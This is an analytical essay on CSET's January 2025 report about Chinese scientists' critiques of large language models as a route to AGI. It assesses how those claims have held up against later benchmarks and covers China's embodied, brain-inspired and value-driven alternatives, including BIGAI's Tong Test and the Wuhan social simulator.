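# "Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models": the CSET report and China's alternative routes to AGI

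## What the report is and the terms it depends on

In January 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, published *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a 28-page report by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang, Maximilian Riesenhuber and Daniel Chou. Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of their developers expect them to grow into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI with the full range of human mental skills. The authors collected statements by leading Chinese scientists who doubt this. They also gathered research papers and government plans that, in their reading, show China pursuing several routes to AGI while American companies pursue one.

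CSET was founded in 2019 and writes mainly for policymakers. Helen Toner, its executive director, describes it in CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) as Washington's first think tank devoted entirely to security and emerging technology. Toner served as the report's "red teamer", whose job is to challenge a draft before publication. Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, was formerly the CIA's senior expert for China open-source analysis, which draws intelligence from published material. Chang specialises in Chinese science and technology, Chou is a data scientist, and Riesenhuber is a professor of neuroscience who co-directs Georgetown's Center for Neuroengineering. The report draws on Chinese interviews, speeches, plans and papers, and includes no original experiments. Riesenhuber's research includes AI modelled on the brain, one of the approaches that would benefit if Washington followed the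 report's advice.

"Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models" examines what Chinese scientists object to in LLMs as a path to AGI, and how China is managing those shortcomings. It argues that an influential part of China's AI community doubts that LLMs alone will lead to AGI, that the Chinese state backs other routes alongside them, and that this breadth may give China an advantage. It recommends that the US government and American institutions support many approaches to AGI instead of a "monoculture" of LLM research, and that the United States monitor Chinese technical work through open sources.

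### How LLMs work and why scaling raises hopes

An LLM is a mathematical function with billions to trillions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Its raw material is text, terabytes of it, which a program cuts into tokens (words or parts of words). The network receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training program then looks at the token that really came next, works out how a small change in each parameter would have made that token more probable, and makes those changes. This calculation, backpropagation, runs again and again over trillions of tokens. In symbols, for a text of N tokens x₁, x₂, … the training lowers the average

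L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss, L, is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the right token, and large when it often puts little probability there. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right tokens.

The transformer, a design Google engineers introduced in 2017, made this practical. For each token, it computes how much weight to give every earlier token, a step called attention, and combines their information accordingly. After the main training, developers usually tune the model on human judgements of its answers. Hannas and colleagues describe the whole approach with a Chinese phrase, "big data, small task", meaning an enormous corpus and one simple job.

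Scaling means enlarging the network, its training data and its computing power. In an endnote, the authors give the scaling law as a rule of thumb that a network's power grows in proportion to all of these. This overstates the measured effect. Researchers have found that the loss falls roughly as a power of the computing used, L ≈ a·C⁻ᵇ, where the exponent b is small. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Returns diminish, but smoothly enough for a company to forecast a model's loss before paying to train it. The formula doesn't show how low the loss must go before a system can plan or reason, and most of the disagreement about LLMs and AGI is about how the loss relates to those abilities.

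One argument for expecting the link to hold is that good prediction requires understanding. For example, being able to add helps in predicting the figure that follows an unfamiliar sum. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, credits this argument to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Hinton goes further and calls prediction "a pretty plausible theory of how the brain is learning". Those who expect the link to hold also have a track record to cite. Successive models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 did better on many tests, including tests of reasoning about other people's mental states, where GPT-3.5 had shown deficits. Progress has continued since, and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, links it to forecasts that AGI could arrive in the near to medium term.

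Hannas and colleagues answer that there is "no theoretical basis" for expecting reasoning to emerge from next-word prediction. No theorem connects the two, but the scaling laws are also observations with little theory behind them, so the lack of a theory is weak evidence either way. The answer depends on what the models turn out to be able to do.

"Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models" limits its study to text-based models but, in an endnote, extends every conclusion to models that also handle images, video and sound. It assumes that new kinds of input and output do not fundamentally add to a model's intelligence. The endnote gives no evidence for this. The assumption matters because several of the Chinese critics object that LLMs lack contact with the physical world.

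### AGI and 通用人工智能

"Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models" defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses "most human cognitive skills across a wide range of tasks". Its examples are image and video understanding, continual learning, planning, reasoning, skill transfer and creativity. The definition comes from the authors' own earlier study, *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020). It sets no threshold for "most" or "wide", so two people could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

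They call this "general artificial intelligence", or GAI. They avoid the abbreviation AGI because it has long been associated with features of biological minds, such as emotion, social intelligence and consciousness, which a generally capable machine may or may not need. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) argues more fully that the human model leads developers to aim for more than is necessary and to overlook other kinds of intelligence. In their view, Chinese word order avoids this problem because "general" comes before "artificial intelligence" as a whole, so the phrase means AI that is general and does not refer to the "general intelligence" of humans.

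They have not kept to this. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025), published four months after the January report, uses AGI throughout and defines it in a footnote in much the same words as before. In a later interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, Hannas and Chang said their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably. They said that Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and that a colleague, Pei Wang, proposed the Chinese term for the same idea. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order but had worried that people would misconstrue the acronym GAI. So GAI in a quotation from the January report can be read as AGI.

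The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) has three English translations, as Fynn Heide noted in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (2023): "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The right one depends on context. CSET has published all three. The January report uses "general artificial intelligence", and the Wuhan report uses "artificial general intelligence". The CSET translator of Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an interview with the director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), chose "general purpose".

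The choice of translation can change what a government appears to want. In May 2023 the Beijing city government called for "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems". This wording counts large models, which already existed, as examples of 通用人工智能. If the term is translated as AGI, the city seems to hold that AGI had already arrived, so "general-purpose AI" must be the closer translation. Readers also disagreed about China's 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which has a clause on exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, took the term to mean AGI, and a commenter replied that "general-purpose" was the better translation. *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), from High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese industry and technology, reports that Chinese technology leaders and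 researchers talk openly about AGI, but policymakers do not seem focused on a race to it. AGI is therefore a safe translation when a Chinese scientist compares 通用人工智能 with the human mind, but the term's use in an official plan is much weaker evidence that AGI is meant.

### Three claims about LLMs

"LLMs will not get us to AGI" can mean several things, and different evidence bears on each.

- *LLMs are a dead end.* AGI will need a fundamentally different kind of system, and work on LLMs does not bring it closer. An AGI with an LLM at its core would refute this.
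- *LLMs are necessary but not enough.* They belong in an AGI, which will also need something they lack, perhaps a body, a lasting memory or a separate mechanism for reasoning.
- *LLMs may suffice, but it is prudent to back other routes as well.* This is a claim about managing risk, and it makes no forecast that LLMs will fail.

The "not enough" claim is hard to pin down because it depends on what counts as an addition to an LLM. For example, OpenAI's o1 works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. One observer may see a better-trained LLM and another an LLM with reasoning added, so they will disagree about whether o1's success counts against the claim. Hannas and colleagues take the first view. They say o1's gains probably come from the technique of reasoning in steps, and that the model still has no "reasoning engine" at its core.

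The prudential claim can be expressed in rough arithmetic. Let p be the chance that LLMs suffice, q the chance that some other route works if they do not, V the value of getting to AGI, and c the cost of the other route. Backing the other route is worthwhile when (1 − p)·q·V is greater than c. Someone who puts p at 0.9 and q at 0.1 should still be willing to spend up to one percent of V. This leaves out a good deal, such as the value of arriving sooner or of ideas that pass from one route to another. But it shows that a firm believer in LLMs can accept the case for diversifying, and that each success of LLMs weakens that case without refuting it.

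The authors move between these positions, often without saying so. In their introduction they promise to cite research in support of Chinese claims about "the non-viability of LLMs as a path to GAI", which is the dead-end position. They open the chapter on Chinese views with scepticism about whether LLMs can lead to GAI "by themselves", which is the milder "not enough" position. Their argument against a monoculture is prudential, since it starts from the condition "If there are limitations to what LLMs can deliver". In a single sentence of the assessment, they credit Chinese scientists and officials with seeing that the limits of LLMs call either for research into different routes or for brain-like algorithms that "supplement LLM performance". The short description on CSET's page for the report is prudential again, with many ranking scientists finding the "singular approach to AGI" ill-advised.

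The Chinese critics of LLMs don't all hold the same view. Zhu Songchun of BIGAI is close to the dead-end view. Tang Jie, who builds LLMs, thinks scaling still has a long way to go but does not guarantee AGI. Counting both simply as critics overstates how much they agree. Their disagreement does little to weaken the proposal to fund alternatives, which depends only on the prudential claim. The report's warning that America may be on the wrong path depends on one of the two stronger claims.

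### The report in time

The newest model the authors discuss is o1, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, and the newest research they cite is also from that autumn. In the month the report appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an LLM that, like o1, reasons at length before answering. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, by the German China-research institute MERICS, R1's performance and low cost caught the world's attention. The timing was awkward for a report on China's alternatives to LLMs, because China had just made its greatest impression so far with an LLM. The authors' examples of Chinese LLM developers with declared AGI goals include Zhipu, Huawei, Baidu and Moonshot AI, but not DeepSeek.

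By May, Hannas and colleagues had made DeepSeek part of their argument. They open the Wuhan report with its success, which they read as a reminder that Chinese organisations may have other routes to AGI, "such as better algorithms or typologically different solutions". R1 is good evidence for better algorithms, but it doesn't support the idea of a different type of system, because it is itself an LLM.

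The January report belongs to a series that began well before ChatGPT. The 2020 study mapped Chinese research on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, cited a survey in which 74 percent of Chinese AI scientists believed that brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI, as did 83 percent of the specialists in that field. The respondents judged the promise of brain-inspired work before LLMs had shown most of what they could do, so the figures are little evidence of how they would compare the two today.

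The 2022 study expanded the scope to some 30 Chinese organisations. In it, Hannas and colleagues wrote that compute-intensive "big data" approaches were the main focus of resources and attention "both in China and globally". The January 2025 report has no figures on how China divides its spending between LLMs and everything else, so we can't tell from it how far that had changed.

A paper on BIGAI appeared in 2023, followed that year by a larger study by the same four authors, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*. The study examined 850 papers from 2018 to 2022 on topics the authors judged to be precursors of AGI, and concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. The authors picked the papers by hand, excluded thousands on routine applications, and state that the collection does not represent Chinese AI research in general. It can show that such work exists and that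 many people do it, but not what share of Chinese AI research it makes up.

After January 2025 the authors turned from what Chinese scientists say about LLMs to what Chinese institutions are building. The May 2025 Wuhan report describes a city-wide test of AI that learns from its surroundings. When *Newsweek* profiled it, Hannas stated the prudential claim most plainly, in a remark that CSET reproduced: "Competing approaches are needed". Hannas, Chang and colleagues' *China's Embodied AI* (2025) followed in December, with Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations replacing Riesenhuber as a co-author. Subtitled "A Path to AGI", it covers AI that learns by acting through a physical or simulated body. The authors concede near the end that embodiment alone "will not lead automatically to AGI", and that much of the research may simply produce more useful robots.

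## What the Chinese critics say and how well it has held up

Hannas and colleagues quote seven scientists at length. Five want to add something to LLMs, and two want to build AGI on a different foundation.

### Supplement or replace

Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, founded Zhipu, one of China's leading LLM companies. Tang thinks that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world", and that the brain may inspire better designs even if machines don't have to work like brains. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, says that LLMs use computing inefficiently, don't truly understand the physical world, and have trouble identifying where one token ends and the next begins. This is harder in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Zhang wants to combine LLMs with physical laws and knowledge graphs, which are databases of explicit facts and the relations between them.

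Huang Tiejun founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed institute that builds large models. He describes LLMs as "static emergence based on big data", meaning that their abilities come from a fixed store of text. He would combine LLMs with embodied systems, which can gain new abilities by acting, and with models of the brain, which works through complex dynamics. Xu Bo, who directs the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), and the neuroscientist Pu Muming base their criticism on biology. Artificial networks grow by adding more of the same units, while the brain has many types of neuron, selective wiring and specialised modules. Xu and Pu also suggest that learning rules modelled on real synapses could improve or replace backpropagation, which takes a lot of computation. None of the five critics calls work on LLMs wasted, and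 Huang, like Tang, expects scaling to keep producing gains.

Zhu Songchun of BIGAI comes close to calling the effort put into LLMs wasted. Zhu compares building better LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon, and complains that they have no cognitive architecture and lack causal and mathematical reasoning. Zeng Yi, who builds brain-like systems at CASIA, believes that AI can become truly meaningful and beneficial "only by mirroring the structure of the human brain". But Zeng said this in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and didn't mention LLMs, so the statement is evidence of confidence in brain-like AI rather than a criticism of LLMs.

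These objections closely match those of Western critics such as François Chollet and Gary Marcus. Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI, and Marcus calls them black boxes that nobody can fully control. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive quoted in the report, credits Marcus with the view that ChatGPT's technical route will not lead to real intelligence.

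By the summer of 2026, Tang and Zhu had moved further apart. In July, Tang told Zhipu's staff in an internal letter that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales, under a plan named "Touch High". TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the plan's four technical priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and safety. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* describes self-training as AI systems creating new knowledge by playing against each other. It also reports Tang's view that machines are beginning to understand and reason, and that AGI comes next. The four priorities include neither a body nor the brain. Tang may still think that AGI needs a body, but Zhipu is pursuing AGI through agents built from LLMs.

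Zhu's view has not changed. On 19 July Zhu spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference for the first time since 2019. In the published text, *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026) ("Zhu Songchun's 20,000-character speech"), Zhu calls an LLM a tool for matching statistical patterns, without real understanding, reasoning or grasp of causes. Zhu also says that more and more people admit that scale alone will not produce AGI. In *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* ("Zhu Songchun: China's AI industry should not be led astray by 'Musk worship'"), the Tencent journalist Xiaojing (晓静, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI companies generally accept that LLMs are not the end point of AGI, but regard them as the most efficient technology available. Xiaojing adds that both sides have interests to protect, and asks whether Zhu's own route is foresight or a still unproven academic bet.

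Zhu now names social intelligence, such as reading intentions and hints, as the last barrier to AGI, and says that every large model fails at it completely. This is too strong, because Hannas and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which LLMs matched adults on complex questions about who believes what about whom. The study used written questions, though, and working with other people requires more than answering those.

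### The literature survey

Hannas and colleagues looked for the same doubts in research papers. They searched CSET's collection of scholarly literature for papers from 2021 onwards, mainly by Chinese authors, that matched both a term for LLMs and a term for AGI. They found 35 papers this way and another 43 through web searches, mostly of Chinese institutes' sites. They rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. Their subject-matter expert reviewed the other 63 and chose 24 as examples of work on problems that keep LLMs from reaching AGI. Institutes in Beijing account for 57 of the 75 Chinese affiliations on the 24 papers.

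The survey shows that such papers exist, but not how common the doubts are. The search terms select authors who write about LLMs and AGI together, which excludes most ordinary work on improving LLMs. The survey also has no comparison group. The same search for American authors might have found just as many critics, in which case the survey would not be evidence of a difference between the two countries. "Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models" also does not describe the 39 papers that its expert passed over.

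Several of the 24 chosen papers try to improve LLMs. One presents a more efficient way to fine-tune them, another adapts them to specialised fields, and a third surveys in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, another LLM company, co-wrote a paper on steering a model's output. An economist's paper welcomes ChatGPT for opening a huge new space for research in the social sciences. An author can work on a flaw in LLMs without thinking it is fatal.

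Zhu is an author of six of the 24 papers. Hannas and colleagues say that having prominent critics among the authors adds authenticity to those critics' public statements, which is fair. But it also means that a quarter of the sample is not independent of Zhu's research programme.

### Two critiques and their experiments

Two of the papers make a direct case against LLMs. Both come from BIGAI, with Zhu as a co-author.

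*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a computer feeds a brain in a vat the signals of a normal life. Putnam argued that such a brain could use the word "vat" fluently without meaning real vats, because it has never encountered one. Ma and colleagues think an LLM is in the same position, since it knows words only through other words.

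Most of the paper reviews other people's tests of GPT-4 and its contemporaries. On the mathematics section of the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, GPT-4 scored 23 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. It did better in subjects such as history and biology, and the authors conclude that it crams instead of reasoning. They also gave it a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad and judged its proof completely wrong.

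The only experiment they ran themselves was a conversation between two sessions of GPT-4, which they opened with the remark that it was hot that day. Within a few turns the sessions were thanking each other and wishing each other a good day, and they never got out of that loop. The authors think this echoes the theory that symbols without grounding in the world lead only to other symbols. It is weak evidence, because they ran only one conversation, used a model trained to be polite, and gave it no topic beyond the weather. Two people who had to keep answering each other's small talk might also end up repeating themselves.

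Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) ran a much better test in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*. (The first author is Tang Xiaojuan, not Tang Jie.) They gave models facts about invented families and rules such as "if x is a parent of y, then y is a child of x". Then they replaced the names of the relations with labels such as "r1" and "r2". This left the logic unchanged, so a system that follows the rules should do equally well on both versions.

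GPT-4 did worse when labels replaced the real words. With step-by-step examples in the prompt, its accuracy in judging whether a conclusion followed fell from 91.1 percent to 67.6 percent, where guessing gives about 50. Its accuracy in working out a rule from examples fell from about 53 percent to 9 percent. Given the real words without the rules, GPT-4 still judged 90.4 percent of the conclusions correctly, so it had been relying largely on what it had learned about families in training.

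Hannas and colleagues cite this work for their claim that a vast memory of text has masked weak reasoning. That is a fair reading for the models of 2023, but the results are more mixed than the claim suggests. On a second set of problems, with sentences like "the squirrel needs the dog", ChatGPT scored 69.0 percent with words and 69.1 percent with labels in place of the nouns and adjectives. Common sense doesn't help with such sentences, so ChatGPT lost nothing when labels replaced the words. The study also tested no humans, who reason better about familiar things too. And Ma and colleagues exaggerate when they report that scores with labels fell close to chance. ChatGPT's scores did, but GPT-4 stayed well above chance at judging conclusions.

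GPT-4 was the strongest model in both papers, so the two critiques still apply to LLMs only to the extent that later models have the same weaknesses.

### The technical premises in late 2026

Hannas and colleagues base their own argument on four premises about LLMs. One is that LLMs lack a "reasoning engine", even when they reason in steps as o1 does.

Since then, LLM-based systems have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions in passing that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming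 (finding the best solution under linear constraints) whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

Ma and colleagues rightly worried that models may have seen the test questions in training. That can't explain solutions to open problems, and it is unlikely to explain the physics results in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026). *TheoPhysEval* gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, a typical one of which would take a world expert up to about a day, and the model got the right final answer on 49. Perhaps nobody can point to a reasoning engine inside these models, but that premise mattered because it was supposed to imply that LLMs could not reason well, and they now do.

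The premise about novel puzzles has held up worst. In an endnote, Hannas and colleagues report that humans solve about 80 percent of the tasks in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and the best AI systems about 30 percent. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The AI figure was already out of date on publication, because OpenAI had announced a score of 75.7 percent for a preview of its o3 model in December 2024. ARC Prize's official leaderboard, *Results*, now lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on that test and 95.8 percent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

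ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is closer to what the Chinese critics had in mind. It consists of small video games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and even the goal by trial and error. Ma and colleagues had argued that LLMs could not form new knowledge this way, citing an experiment in which LLMs did no better than random at finding out which objects set off a machine. Early scores seemed to support them. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post by ddxgz, relayed scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, against a human baseline of 100. In July, Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8 to 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 percent.

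Another premise is that, without retraining, LLMs can't easily take in more new knowledge than fits in the context window, the text a model can work with at once. This is still strictly true, since an ordinary LLM's parameters don't change during use. But a model can do much more without changing them than the authors expected. The Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) reports that Zhipu's latest model has a window of up to a million tokens.

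ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a model's score depends on what it can carry forward. Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could keep only notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9 percent, at a lower cost, with a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Both scores measure learning within a single game. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test the harder question of whether a model can keep building skill over months, as a new employee does.

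The remaining premise, on hallucination, has held up best. Hannas and colleagues argue that a neural network doesn't store facts separately from its guesses, so the ability that lets it handle new questions also makes it invent answers. They conclude that attempts to cure this have reached dead ends. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, agree that some errors follow from the way models learn, but put much of the blame on tests that reward a lucky guess over "I don't know". On one set of factual questions, an older OpenAI model got 75 percent wrong and almost never declined to answer. A newer one declined about half the time and got 26 percent wrong, with almost as many right answers. Hallucination rates therefore depend a good deal on training.

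Error rates are still far from zero. NPR reported in November 2026 on a test of seven chatbots, conducted for a nonprofit, in which 14 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. That figure includes both outdated and made-up information, either of which could cause a voter to miss a deadline.

Success at proofs and puzzles also hasn't carried over fully to ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra, the model that did so well in physics. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, so progress has been very fast. Still, an AI that falls short of a professional on more than half of these projects does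 not yet have the full range of human skills.

### Are these still LLMs?

A defender of the critics can reply that none of this was done by LLMs alone. Today's systems add reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also use tools, external memory and programs that check proofs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* makes a similar distinction between "Base LLMs", which answer without extended reasoning, and "Reasoning Systems". GPT-4.5, a very big base model from early 2025, scored only about 10 percent on the original ARC test, far below o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason and announced two months earlier.

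The reply therefore supports the modest claim that enlarging a next-word predictor would not have been enough. Tang made the same point when he said that scaling does not guarantee AGI. But the reply doesn't support the report's stronger claims, because Hannas and colleagues counted even o1 as an LLM and applied their conclusions to models that also handle images and sound. A defender can't count such systems as LLMs when they fall short and then reclassify their successors when they do well.

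The additions also differ in how much they contribute. A proof checker such as Lean, which accepted the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture, can check whether a proof is valid, but someone or something still has to find it. The set-up that took Astra to 99.9 percent kept the model's own reasoning and supplied no hints about the games. Chollet accepts such set-ups. The Decoder reported that he rules out software built for the benchmark but allows general settings open to every customer.

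So far, the scientists who wanted to supplement LLMs have been closer to the truth than those who wanted to replace them, although the supplementers had not asked for most of the additions that worked best. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. Hannas and colleagues describe it as modelled on how the brain learns from rewards, and by that generous standard today's reasoning models are partly brain-inspired.

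All of these tests take place on a computer, and a system can prove theorems and win two-dimensional games without handling a physical object. Tang, Zhang, Huang, Xu and Pu all believe that AGI needs some contact with the physical world.

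## The alternative routes: brain-inspired, embodied and value-driven AI

The most direct way to give AI that contact is to let it learn through a body. In their December 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues follow the Chinese researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He in defining embodied intelligence as a system that perceives and acts through a physical body and adapts by interacting with its environment. When a robot learns to lift boxes, its cameras and touch sensors register the scene, its program chooses a movement, and the sensors register the result. If the box slips, the training program adjusts the parameters so that a firmer grip is more likely next time. An LLM also gets feedback during its main training, but only about which token came next in a text.

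Advocates of embodied AI expect this loop to supply the grounding that Ma and colleagues say LLMs lack. A robot that has lifted boxes can connect "heavy" with the strain on its motors. Hannas and colleagues list further advantages, which they rightly call "theoretical". Physical constraints should make such a system less prone to hallucinate, it can draw data from everything around it, and robots on a network can share what each has learned.

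A body helps with grounding only if the system learns through it. One of the report's examples is Xialan S02, a humanoid robot for malls and convention centres that recognises faces and remembers where it last saw a person. Its users choose which company's LLM runs it. Like any other LLM, that model learned its words from text, and putting it inside a robot doesn't change that. Chinese researchers also count simulated bodies as embodiment. Simulation is cheap and safe, but programmers had to decide how cups fall and people behave in it, so an agent trained there still learns from a human description of the world.

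Wang Yequan of BAAI and Sun Aixin, a computer scientist in Singapore, go further, writing that embodied AI is either an essential pathway to AGI or should be part of its definition. Under such a definition, an LLM could never be AGI, however capable it became. The definition Hannas and colleagues use mentions only cognitive skills, so it would not rule out an LLM for lacking a body.

Their December report uses official plans, scientists' statements, research centres and publications to document how much effort China is putting into embodied AI. One official guide grades embodied systems in stages, with AGI as the last. This is good evidence of what people intend, but it doesn't show that the method works. The report's most vivid example is a team of factory robots that can build a sports car, then an SUV, then a light truck, sharing what they learn. Such robots would be very valuable to a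 car maker even if they fell far short of the full range of human skills.

### The Wuhan social simulator

The most ambitious project in this series of reports treats a city as the environment. In November 2022 a group led by Peking University set up an AI institute in Wuhan, with Zhu Songchun as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at BIGAI, described it in March 2025 as a virtual society of millions of people. The program combines several kinds of data, models the values of individual agents, and simulates how the society would develop, to show planners the long-term effects of a decision. Version 1.0 was in use by October 2024, when Zhu listed early warning, managing very large cities and monitoring population flow among its applications.

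In the Wuhan report, Hannas and colleagues argue that the simulator is also a route to AGI. The AI would optimise how people behave, learn from what they do, and become more general in the process. The developers make similar claims. Wu Zhiqiang, the institute's executive director, calls the simulator a value-driven form of AGI that differs fundamentally from LLMs. But most of what Wu, Zhu and Chen describe is a forecasting tool for city government. A weather model takes in new data every day without getting better at unrelated tasks, and it is unclear why a model of crowds would be different.

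The report also overstates the evidence of state support. Hannas and colleagues say that a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China "confirmed" the state's backing for the simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulations with many agents but mentions neither Wuhan nor the simulator.

### Value-driven agents

The simulator is based on Zhu's theory. Zhu was a computer vision professor at UCLA before returning to China and becoming the founding director of BIGAI, which was established in September 2020. Hannas and colleagues report that Zhu sets three conditions for general AI: it must handle unlimited tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance; it must be able to generate its own tasks; and it must be driven by values, whereas today's large models are driven by data.

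*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, gives the reasoning. It argues that no list of tasks can define generality, because if a hundred tasks don't make a system general, adding one more won't either. It describes a task as a change from one set of states of the world to another, for instance from an empty cup to a full one. Since the possible states are endless, so are the tasks, and an agent needs values to choose among them.

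Zhu's architecture has three parts, called C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture. U covers the agent's grasp of physical and social rules, and therefore its abilities. V is a set of value functions, which score states of the world by how desirable they are. The scores need not be tied to a particular goal. For example, an agent can prefer tidiness to mess.

One of the paper's examples is a cup dangerously close to the edge of a table. Nobody has told the agent to do anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent gives losing the cup a weight of 10 and the effort of moving it a weight of 1, and that it uses its knowledge of how things fall to estimate a 20 percent chance of an accident. The expected loss from leaving the cup there is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than 1, so the agent gives itself the task of moving the cup. These steps follow the paper's "value-causality-behavior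 chain", in which the agent's values give it a motive, it uses causal knowledge to work out what it can do, and then it acts.

This differs less from an LLM agent than it sounds, because an LLM agent with a standing instruction to keep the house safe might move the cup for the same reason. In both cases a person supplied the concern for safety, either as a value function or as a written instruction.

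The Tong Test (*tong* is the first syllable of the Chinese term for AGI) is meant to measure such agents. It covers five areas of ability: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each has five levels, based partly on how infants develop. Values also have five levels, rising from basic self-interest, such as survival, to higher self-interest, then two levels of social value, and finally the good of the group. To test values, the examiners put the agent in a scene without giving it a goal and watch what it does. The test produces six scores, one for each area of ability and one for values.

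Peng and colleagues sensibly want new scenes for every test, so that an agent can't memorise the answers. They also plan an adapter that uses the platform's own software to supply any ability a candidate lacks. This would let an LLM that can't move take the test, but its score would partly measure the adapter. The paper is a proposal and gives no scores. Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* quotes Goertzel, who thinks such tests are useful tools to play with but not "definitive measurement devices".

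BIGAI's best-known agent is TongTong, a simulated little girl. According to the abstract of Zhu's 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, TongTong lives and learns continuously in simulated environments and makes plans from her own desires and goals. Zhu also calls her "self-conscious", but that is a far stronger claim, and an agent choosing to move a cup is not evidence for it.

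There is better evidence that other kinds of agent struggle in such settings. *TongSIM* (2025) introduced a platform with 115 indoor scenes and larger urban areas. Agents based on reinforcement learning and on multimodal LLMs did well at particular tasks but poorly at long-term planning, complex spatial reasoning and following social norms. This supports Zhu's complaint about the models of 2025. To show that values are the remedy, BIGAI would have to compare TongTong with a current LLM agent in the same unfamiliar rooms.

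### Do built-in values make AI safer?

According to Hannas and colleagues, the values built into Zhu's AI are meant to give it a motive to explore and learn, keep it safe, and keep it in line with Communist Party ideology.

The argument about motivation has weakened somewhat since January 2025. LLM-based agents now explore ARC-AGI-3 games and work out the goal themselves. A household is harder, though, because it has no winning state to discover.

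The authors largely inferred the political purpose themselves. They write that Zhu's approach would calm the leadership's fear of large models and reinforce state ideology "potentially forever", but the remarks they quote from Zhu are about human values, trust and people's livelihood. Peng and colleagues say that an AGI should follow the values of human society "rather than the values of specific individuals or organizations". Such statements don't rule out political control, since the architecture would work with any values, including the Party's, and whoever builds the system decides what society's values are.

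Safety is the purpose that matters most outside China. Hannas and colleagues argue that LLMs have no "moral engine", so developers can only correct bad answers and hope that the corrections carry over to new questions. They cite a 2024 study in which an LLM made widely different ethical choices when given the same dilemma in different languages. In their account, Zhu would replace these ad hoc corrections with an internal requirement to act on first principles.

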